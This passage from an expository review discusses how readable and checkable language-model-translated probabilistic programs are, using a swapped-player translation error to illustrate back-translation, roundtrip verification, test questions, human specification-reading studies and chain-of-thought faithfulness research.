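| Guaranteed safe AI (proposal) | People or language models | Experts and data | Expert audit | Nothing yet |

Most of the automatic checks test only whether a program runs or fits the data. The researchers measured answers, predictions and agreement with people, so their results don't show how often a reader would find a mistake in a program.

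### The argument for interpretable models

Wong and colleagues claim that the system they proposed in 2023 is interpretable by design, because its answers come from "visible, editable, and constrainable world models" and not from hidden computations that need explaining afterwards. They also expect it to be more trustworthy than language models of that period, which invented facts and did not reliably follow rules stated in ordinary language, including rules meant to keep users safe. The inference engine applies the same procedure to every program, and engineers can test it separately from the translator. Wong and colleagues think engineers may want this separation even if larger models learn to reason well.

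The claim about interpretability draws on Rudin's (2018) argument, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, against explaining opaque models after the fact. Such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because one that matched the model exactly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which.

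An explanation can predict a model's output well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simpler model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

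Interpretable models can also be easier to improve. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

This argument supports the step from program to answer in a system like the tug-of-war dialogue, but it doesn't cover the step from text to program, where the translator is usually a language model and therefore opaque. Rudin also says that interpretability can't have an all-purpose definition, because what people can understand and use varies by domain. For example, a cognitive scientist may understand a Church program that a tug-of-war coach can't read.

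### Changing a line and tracing the effect

In the two-player example, a reader can see exactly how the answer depends on an assumption. Let w be the probability that a strong player beats a weak one. After A has beaten B, the probability that A is strong is

0.25 + 0.5w.

With the original value of w, 0.9, the answer is 0.7. Even if strong players always beat weak ones (w = 1), the answer is only 0.75. Someone who thinks A is almost certainly strong therefore has to dispute another assumption, such as the prior of 1/2, or supply more evidence. Two people who disagree about the answer can find the line they disagree about and calculate how much it changes the answer.

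Larger programs rarely have such a simple formula, but a reader can still change a line and run the program again. With rejection sampling, random variation can hide a small effect. The estimate that Gabe had a 23.90% chance of beating Josh came from 1,000 accepted runs. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a reader could easily miss a two-point change in the true probability. Reducing that standard error to half a point would take about 15,000 accepted runs for each version of the program.

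### When the translator swaps the players

Suppose the translator turns "A beat B" into "(beats 'B 'A)". The program then reports a 0.3 probability that A is strong, when the correct answer is 0.7. The program is just as readable, the inference is still exact, and the answers still agree with one another, since the probability that B is strong is now 0.7. Wong and colleagues expect explicit inference to add robustness, but it doesn't help here because the inference engine is working correctly on the wrong observation.

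Raising w could expose the mistake. In the swapped program, the probability that A is strong is 0.75 − 0.5w, so it falls as w rises, and a reader who expects the winner to look stronger would see the opposite. Comparing the condition statement with the sentence would expose the mistake more directly.

Neither method would show why the translator swapped the players. Unlike a hand-written grammar, a language model has no entry for "beat" that an engineer could correct once to fix every sentence. The engineer can repair this program or add an example to the prompt, but the model may still mistranslate the next sentence with "beat".

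The code also doesn't show why the language model chose its variables and numbers. Anyone can see that Codex set "pretty strong" at 60, or that Llama made a low effort improbable for strong racers, but not why. Asking the model for its reasons would produce another explanation after the fact, with the weaknesses that Rudin describes.

Missing variables are harder to notice than wrong ones because the program has no line for the reader to question. Readability helps if the reader already knows what the program should include. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that some judges may not know this. A judge could see the omission and allow for it if the model were transparent. Similarly, someone who knows that a pulled muscle takes weeks to heal can look for the line that carries Kay's injury into the next match.

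Shorter programs are also easier to check. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms contain an error. A transparent formula would also produce a wrong score if someone mistyped an age. But with only three entries, about 3% of the forms would contain an error, and somebody could check all three entries. Similarly, a reader can compare a ten-line program with its text more thoroughly than a hundred-line one.

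### Do people notice the mistakes?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can use formal specifications to check a system. Their 62 participants judged rules for a team in a simple grid-based game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at certain times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

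The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants answered "valid" more often than not, even when the specification allowed the team to lose. In a safety audit, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

Some participants saw the rules as formulas, some as English text and some as a decision tree, depending on the question. They preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

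Reading a probabilistic program is easier than the participants' task in one respect, because a computer works out the consequences, while the participants had to imagine every permitted plan themselves. Comparing single lines of a program with sentences may also be easier than judging a whole system. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers and students who knew a related logic tended to do well at translating its formulas into English. In another experiment, students of a specification language called Z recognised 89% of its symbols but correctly interpreted only 63% of incomplete operations.

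In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people correct its mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

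People who saw a formula with only two inputs were best at guessing what the model would predict. But the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which made the prediction far too high for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the extra information distracted those who saw it from the apartment's odd layout.

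Two changes to the procedure seem to have helped. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula did no worse than the others. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, but it essentially disappeared for participants who also saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The researchers had used the formula to find apartments for which the model's predictions would be wrong. Transparency therefore helped people looking for a weakness in the model, although it hindered people trying to use its predictions. An expert audit is more like the researchers' search than the participants' task, which is a reason to audit programs before anyone relies on them.

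*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) cites earlier work which found that showing a program's structure helps non-programmers inspect its logic and make targeted edits. The tools in those studies showed code as blocks, displayed its execution step by step, or broke a task into smaller goals that users could edit.

The experiments on capture the flag and apartment prices used logical rules and linear formulas, so their figures may not apply to probabilistic programs, but they do suggest some easy precautions. Before seeing the answer, a user could write down whether A should look stronger or weaker after the match, which would make 0.3 stand out. To counter the tendency to approve, Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is right instead of whether a particular one is. A reviewer could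 therefore see "(beats 'A 'B)" beside "(beats 'B 'A)" and choose between them. They also suggest showing example runs along with the rules. B wins the match in every accepted run of the swapped program, which a reviewer could notice without knowing Church.

### Translating the program back into English

Back-translation can also help people who don't read code. A language model describes the program in English, and a person or a second model compares the description with the original text. The swapped program would be described as "B beat A".

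Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured in *claimcheck* how well this works for formal specifications and theorem statements. In one example, similar to the swapped players, the method described in the text should remove the first element of a list, but the formal version describes a method that removes the last. It still passes formal verification, as do all 182 of their faulty specifications in Dafny, a language for verified programs.

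Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a text and a formal version, some matching and some not. In about a third of the pairs, the researchers had rewritten the formal version without changing its meaning, so a checker can't succeed just by noticing edits. In *claimcheck*, one language model describes the formal version without seeing the original text, and another compares that description with the original text. The score averages the percentage of correct versions the checker accepts and the percentage of faulty ones it rejects.

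| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the text with the formal version | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Back-translation scored highest in all four languages, mostly because it rejected fewer correct versions. Dafny was the only language in which it caught a larger share of faulty versions than the single model that had the list (94.5% versus 92.3%). In Lean, it caught a smaller share (88.4% versus 95.9%). Fewer false alarms save reviewers time, but missed faults matter more to someone worried about silent errors.

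The advantage also depends on the judge. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single comparison. In a variant where the judge saw both the formal version and the description, its score with back-translation was within one point of its score with the list alone.

When Amster and colleagues showed the original text to the model writing the description, the checker caught between 6.0 and 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty versions. A model that has seen "remove the first element" tends to read that into the code. People may do the same, so a reviewer might do better to write down what a program means before reading the sentence it came from.

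Earlier results were mixed. Amster and colleagues report that Clover, a system for checking verified code, accepted all 60 correct programs with this method but rejected only 40 to 70% of faulty ones, depending on the kind of fault. In another system, Mathesis, back-translation did clearly worse than direct comparison. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that a successful round trip does not always mean the first translation was right.

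All these tests used logic or ordinary code. With a probabilistic program, back-translation could reveal that the program omits any effect of Kay's injury on later matches, but only if the story includes such an effect.

### Comparing translations and asking test questions

A system can also translate the same text several times and look for disagreement. Suppose a translator swaps the players in 10% of its attempts, independently. Two translations will then disagree 18% of the time, and a person can review those cases. Both will be swapped only 1% of the time. But if an unusual wording causes the swap, the translator may make the same mistake every time, and the translations will agree even though they are wrong.

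In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) combine agreement with back-translation. They translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, then into English, and back into logic. A solver, a program that can prove logical equivalence, compared the two logical versions. If they differed, a language model tried to identify the faulty step and repair it.

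Rules that failed the solver's test had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, according to a separate neural network that compares English texts. The test is therefore informative, but Amrollahi and colleagues stress that passing it doesn't guarantee a correct translation. Finding the faulty step was also difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 did it reliably enough for the repairs to work well, but GPT-5.2 did not.

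The swapped players show how a wrong translation can pass a check that compares programs. "A beat B" becomes "(beats 'B 'A)", which becomes "B beat A" in English and then "(beats 'B 'A)" again. The programs match because only the first step was wrong. Somebody still has to compare the two English sentences, which the solver can't do.

Checking a program with test questions whose answers are known doesn't require a second translation. A reader can tell that A should be the favourite in a rematch without knowing the exact probability that A is strong. The correct program gives A a 66% chance of winning the rematch. The swapped program gives 34% and the version without "mem" gives 50%, so this question exposes both faults.

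However, the same translator shouldn't write the test question. If it always reverses "beat", it will also reverse "Would A beat B again?", and the program will return 66%, which looks correct despite the error. A person could write the test in code or avoid the verb by asking whether A is probably strong.

Such tests are better at finding reversed relations than wrong numbers. If the translator had written 0.6 instead of 0.9 for a strong player's chance against a weak one, A would still win a rematch with probability 0.51 and the program would pass, but its answer to the original question would be 0.55 instead of 0.7. To catch this error, somebody has to supply a known value or a narrower range.

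Some evidence suggests that running tests finds errors that reading misses. Amster and colleagues cite the Verus-SpecGym benchmark, in which a language model acting as judge overlooked a quarter of the faulty specifications that executable tests caught. The benchmark covers verified code, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much test questions would help with probabilistic programs.

### Written reasoning as an alternative

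Most people can read a reasoning model's chain of thought more easily than a program in Church or Stan, but the steps in a chain of thought don't necessarily determine the model's answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly. They introduced an error into one step of the model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, the error reached the final answer in only 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths problems. In most of the other cases, the model got the right answer without mentioning the altered step. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the error reached the answer in 40.9% of cases.

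The two sets had different kinds of alterations, but a further experiment suggested that difficulty was the main cause. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the error carried through to the answer in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic. A small model trained for reasoning carried fewer errors through to its answers overall.

In a probabilistic program, the effect of a line doesn't depend on how hard the question is for a language model. This makes the program easier to inspect, but it also removes a chance to recover from mistakes. A language model that wrote the players in the wrong order might still get the winner right and answer correctly, but an interpreter given that order always returns 0.3.

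Reading a chain of thought also doesn't reliably show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) estimated each step's importance by having a model continue the reasoning many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. In one geometry solution, two sentences both suggested checking for a mistake, but only one changed the probability of reaching the model's final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. The experiments used small Qwen3 models and maths problems.

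The equivalent test on a program is much simpler. A reader can delete a condition statement and run the program again. In the gallstone example, doing this with the statement about the patient's flatulence shows that the symptom hardly mattered.

Written reasoning may still be useful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though the test covered only one kind of misleading hint. The paper also notes that symbolic translation isn't feasible for some open-ended reasoning. In those cases, a chain of thought may be the only record a reader can get.

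Some translators, including ScenicNL and the Model Synthesis Architecture, produce an English text before the code. This text can help a reader find assumptions that need checking, but the finished program may depart from it, as some of the canoe-racing programs did. The reader therefore has to check the program itself to find out which assumptions produced the answer.
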